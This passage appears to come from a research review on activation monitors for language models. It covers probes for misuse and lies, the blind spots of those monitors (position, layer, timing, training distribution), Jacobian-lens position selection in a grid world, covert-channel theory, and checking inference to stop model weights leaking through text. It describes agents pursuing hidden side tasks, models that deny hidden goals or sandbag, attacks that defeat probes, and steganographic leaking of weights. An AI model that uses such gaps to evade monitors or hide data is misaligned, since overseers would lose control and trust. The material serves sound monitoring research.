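These are strong results against people trying to extract dangerous information, which has to appear in the output in some form. They provide little evidence about computation that never reaches the text. The second stage of the cascade examines only the exchanges that the first probe flags, so the whole system misses any exchange that the first probe misses because of its position rule.

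### A monitor with a running memory

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a different monitor design from the AI company Reflection AI. A small recurrent network reads the activations of the company's Beam model at every token and keeps a fixed-size summary of the conversation so far. At each token, a learned gate determines how much of the old summary to replace, and the network computes a harm score from the updated summary.

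The probe's training data consisted of over a million labelled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. With thresholds set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks in the test set and had a false alarm rate of 5.44 percent on the test conversations. A text monitor using the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7 percent of the harmful chunks.

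The comparison favours the probe because it had specialised training, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model making one judgement per chunk. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other text classifiers did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. The recurrent design was better than the other probes at finding where harm occurred in a conversation, but no better than the best of them at deciding whether the conversation contained any.

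A running summary can lose old information. If the gate replaced 1 percent of the summary at each token, less than 1 percent of the original content would remain after 500 tokens. A trained gate can keep important content for longer, but only if the network identifies it as important when it first appears. Alfano and colleagues found that detection declined in longer conversations for both text monitors and probes, but the longer conversations also differed in content. They did not test a model that was trying to evade the monitor.

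### One token against many in the FIBS study

The most direct comparison between reading one token and reading many comes from the research group FAR.AI. In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, released a training set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. For example, a tool might report that a test failed and the model might then say that it passed. They trained four kinds of probe on it, each reading six layers between 30 and 90 percent of the way through the network:

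- **LinearEnsemble** reads one token, with a separate linear probe for each layer, and averages the results.
- **MLPEnsemble** reads the same token but replaces each linear probe with a small neural network.
- **EFC** joins the six layers' vectors at each token, compresses them, and summarises all the tokens by their mean and covariance. The covariance records which features vary together from token to token. The order of the tokens makes no difference.
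- **Axial** is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers, and repeats this four times.

The axial probe comes closest to reading the whole grid, but it skips most layers and every token before the final user and assistant turns. Reading everything would take a lot of compute, since even six layers of a 10,000-token transcript contain about 246 million numbers in a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries.

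SHADE-Arena is a test in which an AI agent does an assigned job and, in half of the runs, also pursues a hidden side task. The monitor has to identify the steps from the point where the side task begins. The table compares the probes on held-out FIBS transcripts, using the largest Qwen3.5 model, and on SHADE-Arena with Kimi K3 as the agent:

| Probe | Tokens read | AUROC on FIBS (Qwen3.5) | AUROC on SHADE-Arena (Kimi K3) | Parameters for Kimi K3 |
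|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | One | 0.925 | 0.89 | 43,000 |
| MLPEnsemble | One | 0.956 | 0.94 | 11.0 million |
| EFC | Many | 0.997 | 0.98 | 5.5 million |
| Axial | Many | 0.998 | 0.98 | 8.1 million |

For the one-token probes, the FIBS figures are averages over the six separate layers, so the combined probes may do somewhat better.

The MLPEnsemble probe has the most parameters, so size alone can't explain why the multi-token probes did better on Kimi K3. But the multi-token probes also combine information across layers before scoring it, so their advantage might not come from the extra tokens. On the other large models, all four probes were within 0.05 of one another on SHADE-Arena, so reading one well-chosen token often worked nearly as well as reading several.

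The strongest probe reached an AUROC of 98.7 percent on SHADE-Arena, compared with 97.7 percent for the best text monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, a similar test, the figures were 98.0 and 97.6 percent. The gap was wider when the monitors could flag only 1 percent of harmless steps. At that threshold, the EFC probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a Kimi K3 text monitor.

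Some of this advantage may come from unequal information. The agent's activations could reflect the instruction to pursue the side task, which was in its context. The text monitors received neither the system prompt nor the agent's reasoning.

### Asking a question to bring the information to a known position

One token can work so well in these tests because the researchers first ask the model about what it did. This moves the relevant information to a position they have chosen:

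1. After each tool call, they add a user's question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and supply the reply "No."
2. As the model processes these new tokens, its attention heads read the KV cache at earlier positions, including those of the tool call. Information about the action can therefore reach the new tokens.
3. The probe reads the activations there. A one-token probe reads the last token before the end-of-turn marker, which is the full stop after "No" if the tokenizer splits it off.
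4. They repeat the process with the reply "Yes." and subtract that score from the score for "No."

Suppose the probe gives "No." a score of 0.8 for falsehood and "Yes." a score of 0.3. The difference is 0.5, which suggests that "No" is the lie. If something irrelevant in the transcript raises both scores by 0.1, the difference doesn't change.

The question and the reply are now the final turns, so even the EFC and axial probes read only those. Anything they detect about the tool call has reached those turns through attention, so nobody has to know in advance where in a long transcript the evidence is.

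The method depends on the model retrieving the right information when asked. The choice of question changed a probe's SHADE-Arena AUROC by as much as 0.33 on the smallest Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 on versions with at least 9 billion parameters. A question about unrequested actions might not prompt the model to retrieve an intermediate result stored at a row of dots, and Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test whether it does. The monitor also has to run the model on the extra tokens twice per step, so it takes more compute than a probe that reuses activations the model has already computed.

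Another limit is that a lie detector can't detect a goal that the model doesn't represent when it answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. On five of them, the probes separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 90.4 and 99.7 percent. On a model trained to underperform at maths, the AUROC was only 63 percent. It rose to 93 percent when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour, which suggests that the model hadn't represented its denial as false until then.

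### A high AUROC can hide a useless alarm

A monitor in use needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't show how well the monitor works at any particular one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe that used the mean activation of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen in advance for a 5 percent false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases.

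This can happen because AUROC measures how often an unsafe example scores above a safe one. If a few safe examples score higher than every unsafe one, AUROC barely falls, but a strict limit on false alarms can force the threshold above all the unsafe scores.

Repeated readings make the limit harder to meet. If each reading of a harmless task has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm, ten independent readings have a 40 percent chance of raising at least one. Gao's test was severe because it counted alarms over ten attempts at each task. Gao had also planned for at least 40 unsafe cases. The zero is therefore a warning about one monitor and doesn't show how often activation monitors fail. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results at a 1 percent false alarm rate are more encouraging, but they set the alarm thresholds on the same data they used for testing.

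On a fixed set of attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that combining Anthropic's probes with small language models fine-tuned to classify text could be more robust than using either alone. Their results also suggest that, on the same attacks, the probes were about as robust as the fine-tuned models.

Training can produce models that defeat activation monitors, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found with linear probes.

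### Whether skipping template tokens and punctuation matters

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to run one safety monitor with and without template, punctuation or filler positions and compare what it catches.

The closest evidence comes from a different task than detecting harmful behaviour. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) evaluated signals for choosing tokens whose activations are worth translating into text. Removing every template position raised the signals' AUROC by 0.016 on average, but the effect varied by setting, from a fall of 0.105 to a rise of 0.187. The best signal changed in 4 of 14 settings.

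Bajwa and Poesio removed template tokens from their high-stakes data because these tokens were the same in both classes and made up 53 percent of a training example. All the high-stakes probes they compared used the reduced set, so the comparison doesn't show whether removing the tokens helped or hurt. Removing tokens can make a signal easier to detect in an average. In the 1,000-token example, removing 500 tokens of pure noise would double the rise in the mean to 0.04, while the standard error would grow only from 0.032 to 0.045. But if the removed tokens included the five with the signal, there would be nothing left to detect.

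Averaging over template tokens could therefore work worse than leaving them out, even if one of them contained the best evidence. A fair test would also need to include a rule that can pick out single positions, such as a window or learned attention. Researchers can also choose positions by measuring where the model stores information, which doesn't require labels for the behaviour they want to catch.

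### Five blind spots

A monitor can fail in several ways that need different remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

- **Position.** Researchers have shown that a monitor can read the right tokens and still lose the signal by averaging, as Google's mean probe did on long prompts. They have also shown that models use information at dots and commas. That a safety monitor would miss harmful computation because it skips such tokens is still an inference. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* gives another reason to check several positions. It reports that when models cheated on coding tasks, the activations during their reasoning and those during their answers came apart. A probe trained on one may therefore not work on the other.
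- **Layer.** The best layer varies with what a probe is looking for. In the 32-layer model that Bajwa and Poesio studied, they selected layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. A monitor fixed at one layer could miss information that is readable only at another, but none of these studies documents a deployed monitor failing for this reason.
- **Time of reading.** This one has been shown directly. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. On Mistral-7B, they succeeded 68 percent of the time, with or without a probe that read the prompt. A probe that read the response and could stop it cut this to 2.5 percent, or one attack in 40. The response probe made no difference to another type of attack, which succeeded 95 percent of the time, so reading later isn't always enough. Kramár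 and colleagues' Gemini probes read only the input, so they can't detect anything that first appears while the model is answering.
- **Kind of representation.** On Kimi K3, the small neural networks in MLPEnsemble scored 0.94 on SHADE-Arena and the linear probes 0.89, although both read the same token and layers. Linear probes can therefore miss usable information at a position they read. It is only an inference that monitors miss important information in attention patterns, which none of these probes reads directly. The choice of target matters as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect statements that a model believes are false, which leaves out statements that are true but misleading.
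- **Training distribution.** The evidence is strongest here. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes scored between 0.948 and 1.000 on new examples of the kind they were trained on, but none scored above 0.706 on lies told in role-play. Google's attention probe failed on long prompts until its training included some. Thresholds can fail to carry over too. In Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give a 10 percent false alarm rate gave 18.7 to 20.0 percent.

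Reading more positions directly addresses only the failures caused by skipping positions. A monitor that read every comma and dot could still miss a pattern because it used the wrong layer or because its training data never contained that pattern.

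## Choosing positions by measurement in a grid-world experiment

A full search for where a model stores something needs a separate labelled probe for every layer and position. With 20 layers and 50 positions, that means 1,000 probes for each new behaviour. Guessing the location instead can make the information look absent if the guess is poor. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a model doesn't encode something.

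In November 2026, Dimofte and colleagues proposed a way to choose which positions to probe without labels or trained probes. They use the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly each activation relates to a chosen topic, then probe the positions where the relation is strongest.

### How the Jacobian lens gets from an activation to words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in 2026 to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later. The lens averages a table of derivatives, the Jacobian, over many texts and positions to get one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers in each vector, so each matrix has about 8.3 million entries.

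The product $J_\ell h$ estimates what a whole activation $h$ contributes to the final layer. This is an extrapolation, because derivatives are accurate only for small changes. The model's final normalisation $N$ and output matrix $W_U$ then turn the estimate into probabilities for words:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,N(J_\ell h))$$

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* shows that a word's rank depends only on the inner product of $h$ with a fixed direction for that word. The lens therefore works like a set of linear probes, one for each token in the vocabulary, with weights taken from the model instead of learned from labelled examples.

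The averaging determines what the lens can detect. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens amplifies a direction $v$ by

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The other two factors range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent that effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across contexts ($\rho_c$). A direction with an effect of 10, $\rho_\tau = 0.9$ and $\rho_c = 0.1$ scores 0.9, while one with an effect of 2 and both consistencies at 0.9 scores 1.62. So the lens can largely miss a direction with a large effect if that effect depends on the context.

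### Loudness

Dimofte and colleagues define the loudness of a signal as the log of the total probability that the lens gives to a set of words $V_s$ associated with it:

$$L_s(h) = \log \sum_{w \in V_s} \text{lens}(h)_w$$

Suppose the vocabulary contains only four words, and at one position the lens gives "left" 64 percent, "right" 24 percent, "the" 9 percent and "wall" 3 percent. The words "left" and "right" total 88 percent, so the loudness for that word list is $\log 0.88$, or −0.13. At another position, where the two words total 12 percent, the loudness is −2.1, which is quieter because values closer to zero mean greater loudness.

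Swapping the probabilities of "left" and "right" would not change the loudness. The loudness indicates that an activation relates to direction, but a probe is still needed to determine which direction.

### Two models in a grid world

The test used a navigation task from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and its own position. It reasons in writing and then answers UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. Dimofte and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on grids from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15.

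The researchers labeled a position in the reasoning by cutting the text off there and making the model answer immediately. The probe had to predict that answer from the activation at the same position. Each label required a separate run of the model, so a full search would have taken a lot of compute.

They built the list of direction words from a few starting words, adding tokens with similar spellings or meanings, such as the Spanish "derecho" for "right". After they removed some false matches, the list had 446 tokens for GPT-OSS-20B and 643 for Qwen. They then chose each model's layer with the highest average loudness, layer 15 in GPT-OSS-20B and layer 27 in Qwen. At that layer, they took the 20 loudest positions in each piece of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning and the 60 loudest in each of Qwen's, which were much longer.

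The table gives the balanced accuracy of probes trained and tested on the same kind of position. Balanced accuracy counts each of the four moves equally, so guessing would score 0.25.

| Positions | GPT-OSS-20B, linear | GPT-OSS-20B, small network | Qwen, linear | Qwen, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudest by Jacobian lens | 0.800 | 0.860 | 0.503 | 0.621 |
| Loudest by logit lens | 0.726 | 0.790 | 0.450 | 0.547 |
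| Random | 0.655 | 0.721 | 0.347 | 0.396 |

Most of the advantage comes from where the probe reads rather than where it was trained. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions scored 0.751 on loud positions, about two thirds of the way from 0.655 to 0.800. A probe trained on loud positions scored 0.609 on random ones. It therefore makes sense to train a probe on varied positions if it has to work everywhere, and to trust its scores more at loud positions.

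The lens can't replace the probe. When Dimofte and colleagues took the move that the lens ranked highest at layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, they scored 0.266, barely better than guessing. In the layers around layer 15, the lens ranked DOWN highest at 73 to 88 percent of positions.

### Checking that loud positions aren't trivial

The researchers removed every token on the word list, along with the two tokens on either side, because a loud position could just be one where the model has written "left", which any probe could detect. Accuracy still increased with loudness in both models, but with the logit lens, the trend disappeared in GPT-OSS-20B.

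Many of the remaining tokens where the lens gave direction words the highest probability had little meaning of their own, such as commas, brackets, arrows and digits in coordinates. The highest in GPT-OSS-20B was 89 percent, at the comma in "From (7, 1)". But the surrounding text often revealed the move. A model that writes "(1,7) -> (2,7)" has specified a step without naming a direction, so a text monitor could have identified the step too. The result is therefore less relevant to rows of dots, where the text reveals nothing.

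Loud positions may also simply be where the model is about to state its answer, since the labels came from the model's own answers. To test this, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the goal was to the left or right of the model's position, a label they could read from the grid rather than from the model's answers. In GPT-OSS-20B, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 0.60 in the quietest tenth of positions to 0.91 in the loudest (guessing would score 0.5). This control is only partial, because a model usually moves left when the goal is on the left.

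The loudness of words about the grid's contents, such as "wall", had no consistent relationship with the accuracy of direction probes, and the two kinds of loudness were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that loudness doesn't just mark positions that are informative about everything. If it did, the loudness of words like "wall" should also predict where direction probes do well.

The researchers also meant to use the grid words for a second test of the method, with probes that predicted the contents of any given cell. Those probes did poorly at every kind of position, so the test was inconclusive. One reason is that the researchers gave each probe both an activation and the cell's coordinates. A linear probe adds the contributions of the two, so the activation shifts its scores in the same way for every cell, and the probe can't look up a particular cell in a stored map. Arghal and colleagues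 had used the same design and concluded from the linear probe's poor results that GPT-OSS-20B stores the map in a non-linear form. That conclusion now looks less certain.

Sentence-final punctuation was a natural rival, since models sometimes summarise a sentence there. For this comparison, the researchers chose one position from every sentence in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning:

| Position chosen in each sentence | Linear | Small network |
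|---|---|---|
| Loudest by Jacobian lens | 0.606 | 0.677 |
| Final punctuation | 0.580 | 0.657 |
| Random | 0.509 | 0.584 |

Punctuation did slightly worse than the loudest token and clearly better than a random token. It also did slightly better than the token that was loudest by logit lens, which scored 0.571 and 0.639. All the scores are lower than before because this rule has to take a token from every sentence, including those that have nothing to do with the next move.

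The linear probe trained at punctuation scored only 0.489 on the loudest tokens and 0.413 on random ones. The model may store the information in a different form at punctuation. If so, a monitor that reads both punctuation and other tokens might need a separate probe for each.

Loud positions may also tend to come late in the reasoning, when the model has already settled on a move and any probe could predict the answer more easily. Comparing them with random positions from the same part of the reasoning would show how much of their advantage this explains.

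### Position mattered more than layer

Dimofte and colleagues also trained probes at nearly every layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the accuracy of linear probes on loud positions varied by only 0.023 across layers 11 to 20. The loudest layer, 15, scored 0.800, compared with 0.818 at the best layer and 0.798 at layer 12, halfway through the network. For this signal, choosing the loudest layer gave no meaningful improvement over choosing a middle layer.

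In GPT-OSS-20B, choosing loud positions over random ones raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.16 at every layer tested, even though the researchers had ranked the positions only once, at layer 15. In Qwen, the gain was as high as 0.25, but the results are less certain because they come from 52 test examples, compared with 720 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Fitting the lens takes the most compute of any part of the method, but a company would do it only once for each model and could then reuse the lens for many signals. But the lens in this experiment may have had an advantage because the researchers fitted it on the models' own grid-world transcripts. A company monitoring varied traffic would have to fit its lens on more general text.

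### What a word list can miss

A safety monitor would need a word list for something like deception, and that list is harder to write than one for directions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a Jacobian lens to track whether Qwen3-8B represented a statement as false. Its list needed 35 Chinese terms as well as 15 English ones, because the lens returned words in both languages. Dimofte and colleagues found that removing a random fifth of their direction words never changed which layer had the strongest signal, but their test doesn't show what happens when a list lacks a whole language or aspect of a concept.

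Some concepts have no single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives the example of "black hole", for which the ordinary lens can return only "black", which would fit "black coffee" equally well. A plan to deceive may also have no matching word, and choosing positions by loudness could then lead the monitor away from the ones that matter.

Loudness also measures only what a probe can decode. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the grid from the chat-template tokens around GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, but patching those tokens at a single layer didn't change the model's moves. Patches changed the moves only when they covered every layer at once, and only at the grid or at the token just before the answer. Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for early detection or triage but not for judging whether a model is safe. The same limits apply to a probe whose position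 was chosen by loudness.

The nearest safety-related evidence comes from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, then tested how well earlier activations predicted the symbol. One score was the log-probability that a Jacobian lens gave to words about evaluation, minus the log-probability it gave to words about real use. On real user conversations, this score had an AUROC of 0.821 at the template tokens that open the model's turn, but 0.477 halfway through the reasoning. A score built around just two words, "fictional" and "simulation", had an AUROC of 0.676 at the same template tokens. On another set of prompts, both scores were close to chance at those tokens.

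These results suggest that position and word list both matter a lot. But the researchers used the lens score as the detector rather than to decide where to train a probe, so the method that worked in the grid world remains untested on a safety-relevant signal.

### What a test on deception would look like

Such a test needs cases where researchers know the truth and the model's text doesn't reveal the lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a small set that could be a starting point. It has 16 pairs of cases. In each case, a policy and a customer's record determine whether the customer is entitled to something, and the model answers yes or no under an honest or a deceptive framing. The researchers read the Jacobian lens at three positions they had chosen themselves: the relevant field in the record, the end of the question and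 the first token of the answer.

A larger version could test whether loudness chooses better positions:

1. Collect cases where the same instructions sometimes lead to a lie and sometimes don't, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the instructions.
2. Fix the word list in advance, in every language the model tends to use internally, and fit the lens on general text.
3. Choose positions by loudness on unlabelled transcripts. Train the same kind of probe there, at the last token, at punctuation, at template tokens and at random positions from the same part of the text, with an equal number of tokens for each rule.
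4. Compare how many lies each probe catches at a fixed false alarm rate, on a kind of deception that was absent from its training.
5. Copy activations from honest runs into deceptive ones, at loud and at quiet positions, and check which copies change the answer.

Some cases should include filler tokens, where the surrounding text can't explain a high score. The researchers should also run a full probe search on a sample of the transcripts, to measure how often choosing positions by loudness misses one where the lie is decodable.

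## How computer security bounds covert channels, from operating systems to language model output

Any monitor that selects which positions to read will leave some activations unread. Computer security engineers have faced a similar problem since the 1970s. They can't watch every path by which a program might leak a secret, so they list the paths they can find and limit how much information each can carry. Researchers now apply the same approach to language model output.

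### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data, such as a company that gives its salary records to a supplier's payroll program. The operating system can stop the program from opening other files, but the program needs the salaries to do its job. The company wants a guarantee that the program won't pass the data on to the supplier.

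Some leaks use ordinary features, such as a file that the supplier can also open. Others are harder to spot. The program could hide a few digits in the amount on the bill, since the supplier gets a copy. It could also vary the load it puts on the machine while another of the supplier's programs measures how fast the machine is running. The load is then a covert channel, a path that carries information although the system was not designed to communicate by it. Other users' activity adds noise, but Lampson pointed out that the program can still send information reliably by using a suitable code, though perhaps very slowly.

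One remedy is to forbid the program to call any other program, which is too strict to be practical. Another is to let the customer control what goes into each channel. The customer could work out the bill from a published price list, leaving the supplier only the choice of accepting or refusing the job. The operating system would have to keep the machine's load to a pattern the customer specified, for example by slowing the program down or adding fake disk activity. This could take a lot of machine time, so Lampson suggested bounding the capacity of the covert channels instead if the customer can accept some leakage.

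### Listing what programs share

Engineers have to find a channel before they can bound it. In 1983 Kemmerer proposed doing this with a shared resource matrix. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) describes the method:

1. List every operation that programs can request from the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a process.
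2. Make a table with a row for each operation and a column for each shared variable. Mark a cell R if the operation reads the variable and M if it modifies it.
3. Add indirect reads. If an operation changes variable B according to the value of variable A, then any operation that reads B also indirectly reads A.
4. Check the columns that contain both an R and an M. Rule out harmless cases, such as two programs that are allowed to communicate anyway.
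5. For each remaining case, work out whether two programs could really use it to communicate.

Many systems, for example, used to number processes consecutively, so starting a process both read and modified a shared counter. A program that started two processes and got the numbers 51 and 53 learned that another program had started one in between.

The matrix can miss operations that the description of the system leaves out. Of three variables examined in an operating system called Secure Xenix, a matrix based on the manuals missed about half the relevant operations for one and a third for another, compared with an automated analysis of the source code. Automated tools can also flag flows that don't cause covert channels. One tool flagged 68 suspicious flows in a system called SCOMP, and only 14 caused covert channels. A bound on total leakage covers only the channels that someone has found,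 and Lampson had already doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Capacity, and a channel that flips one bit in ten

The capacity of a channel is the most information that it can carry reliably. Let $X$ be what the sender puts in and $Y$ what the receiver observes. Their mutual information is the receiver's uncertainty about $Y$ beforehand, minus the uncertainty about $Y$ that would remain for someone who knew $X$. Capacity is the largest value this can take, whatever mix of inputs the sender uses:

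$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y), \qquad I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose the sender puts in a 0 or a 1, and the channel flips it 10 percent of the time. The best the sender can do is use both equally often. The output is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Someone who knew the input would still not know whether the channel had flipped it, and that uncertainty is

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 = 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

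The capacity is therefore $1 - 0.47$, or 0.53 bits per use.

Using the channel $n$ times carries at most $n$ times as much information as using it once. The $n$ outputs can hold at most $n$ bits. If each flip is independent of the others, the flips account for $0.47n$ bits of uncertainty, which leaves at most $0.53n$ bits for the message. A good code can correct errors by spreading a message over many uses, but it can't exceed this limit. Sending a 64-bit encryption key reliably would take at least 121 uses.

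The argument depends on the flips being independent. If they came in predictable runs, the receiver could partly correct for them, and $n$ uses could carry more than $0.53n$ bits.

Security engineers usually want a rate per second, which is harder to work out when some signals take longer than others. Millen's method, which the National Computer Security Center recommends, counts the number of different messages $N(t)$ that fit into $t$ seconds:

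$$C = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{\log_2 N(t)}{t}$$

For example, if a 0 takes one second to send and a 1 takes two, then $N(t) = N(t-1) + N(t-2)$. This grows by a factor of about 1.618 per second, so the capacity is $\log_2 1.618$, or 0.69 bits per second. In Secure Xenix, a channel based on whether one of the system's tables was full had a capacity of 47.6 bits per second. To find the maximum capacity, the calculation assumes no noise and no other programs on the machine.

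### Close it, slow it or audit it

Once engineers know a channel's capacity, they have three options:

- **Close it.** They can stop programs from sharing the resource, for example by giving each security level its own section of memory. This wastes memory when one section is full and another is empty.
- **Slow it.** They can add noise or delays. Assigning process numbers at random makes the counter nearly useless as a channel and costs almost nothing. "Fuzzy time", which makes the clocks that programs can read less exact, slowed one VAX computer by 5 to 6 percent.
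- **Audit it.** They can log the operations involved and look for misuse. This is difficult because a leak can look like normal activity, and because a program can encrypt what it leaks.

The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's standard for secure computers, included *A Guideline on Covert Channels* for developers. The guideline classes rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the time displayed text at about that rate. Under the guideline, channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system should be able to audit any channel that could exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

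The 1993 guide turned these figures into a policy. Under it, developers should eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second where they can, reduce the rest to 1 bit per second or less, and audit any that stay above 0.1. They can ignore slower channels. But the National Computer Security Center acknowledged that no specific security policy justified these numbers, which reflected how much slowdown users would tolerate and how fast old terminals ran.

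### Why a low rate can still be too much

The damage from a leak depends on the size of the secret as well as the speed of the channel. In the first of two cases the 1993 guide compares, a system processes 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. That is a hundred times the rate the Orange Book calls high, but leaking one image would still take over three minutes, and an hour would expose less than 0.2 percent of the images.

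In the second, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to ignore under the general policy, would leak a key in under 11 minutes, and the attacker could then use it for the rest of the eight hours. Protecting the key for the full eight hours would require a limit of about 0.002 bits per second.

A limit for small secrets therefore has to cover the total number of bits that could leak while the secret is still useful. Rates can be particularly misleading for channels that work only once. The average rate of such a channel over a long enough period is almost zero, even if its single use revealed a password.

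### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer proposed a much stricter standard in 1982, which allows no leakage at all. Let $w$ be a sequence of inputs from everyone using a system, ending with a request from user $Y$, and let $Y(w)$ be the output that $Y$ receives. Now delete every input that came from user $X$, and call the shorter sequence $w/X$. User $X$ does not interfere with $Y$ if

$$Y(w) = Y(w/X)$$

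for every possible $w$.

The process counter fails this test. If $X$ starts a process just before $Y$ does, $Y$ gets number 52 instead of the 51 it would have got without $X$'s input. Giving each user a separate counter would fix the problem.

Checking every sequence directly is impossible, but Goguen and Meseguer proved that checking one step at a time is enough. Each input from $X$ has to leave the system in a state that $Y$ could not distinguish, now or later, from the state before that input.

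A system that passes has no small-message problem, because $X$ can't send $Y$ even one bit. But the proof covers only the outputs in the mathematical model. If the model leaves out how long each operation takes, the proof doesn't rule out timing leaks. Programs that share a processor or memory also rarely meet such a strict standard, so engineers still need capacity limits.

### Recomputing a language model's answers

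A model's weights are secret, often around a terabyte in size, and stored on servers that send out huge amounts of text. An attacker who controlled those servers could hide pieces of the weights in answers to ordinary users. Hiding a message in innocent-looking content is called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes detecting it by running the model again on a trusted machine.

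Looking for strange text would not be enough to catch hidden messages. A 2002 theorem shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for any practical detector there is some way to hide messages in text that the detector flags barely more often than ordinary text. How much someone can hide this way depends on the text's entropy, meaning how unpredictable it is.

Rinberg and colleagues therefore try to remove the unpredictability. A model's answers vary because software picks each token at random, using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who knows the prompt, the weights and the seed can predict nearly every token, which leaves very little room for a hidden message.

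The check works as follows:

1. A trusted system logs the prompt, answer and seed for every request.
2. A separate verification server picks log entries at random.
3. It runs the prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the next-token probabilities at every position.
4. At each position, it draws a token using the same seeded random numbers and compares it with the token that the original server sent.

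The verifier always uses the sent tokens as context, so one mismatch doesn't affect later positions. A single pass is also much faster than regenerating the answer one token at a time.

Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 60 percent and "big" 40 percent, and the software picks "large" whenever the random number is below 0.6. If the number is 0.35, an honest server sends "large", so "big" would be evidence of tampering.

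### Why some harmless randomness remains

Two machines that both run the model correctly can still occasionally choose different words. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change with the number of requests a server is handling. If the random number is 0.59995, a machine that calculates a 60 percent probability for "large" will pick "large", while one that calculates 59.99 percent will pick "big".

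Rinberg and colleagues measured how often this happens by sending the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times. The answers split two ways at about 5 percent of the points where they could have split. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, only 0.2 percent of points did, so most of the variation seems to come from how a busy service runs the model.

The verifier allows for this by estimating how likely small numerical errors are to produce each token. In the example, "big" would get a high score if the random number was 0.59995 and a score near zero if it was 0.35. The software that Rinberg and colleagues tested picks tokens by a different method, but near-ties cause the same problem there.

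### How the remaining randomness limits the leak

An attacker who wants to avoid detection can send only tokens that the verifier would accept. If $A_t$ is the set of acceptable tokens at position $t$, an answer of $T$ tokens can carry at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits}$$

A token position can carry hidden information only if verification would accept more than one token there, and two acceptable tokens carry at most one bit. In the main experiments, about 2 percent of tokens were at near-ties. If each of these had two acceptable tokens, a 500-token answer could carry at most about 10 bits. Without verification, the model could output any of tens of thousands of tokens at each position, so each token could carry about 16 bits and the same answer about 8,000 bits.

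The measured limit is looser because the scores are imperfect. On the largest model tested, about 0.1 percent of honest tokens got the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second check for low-scoring tokens. If the token is one of the model's eight most likely choices, they label it suspicious and count it as 3 bits, since $\log_2 8 = 3$. They label it dangerous only if it is outside the top eight.

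The experiments covered four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification reduced the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5 percent of what was possible without it. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one.

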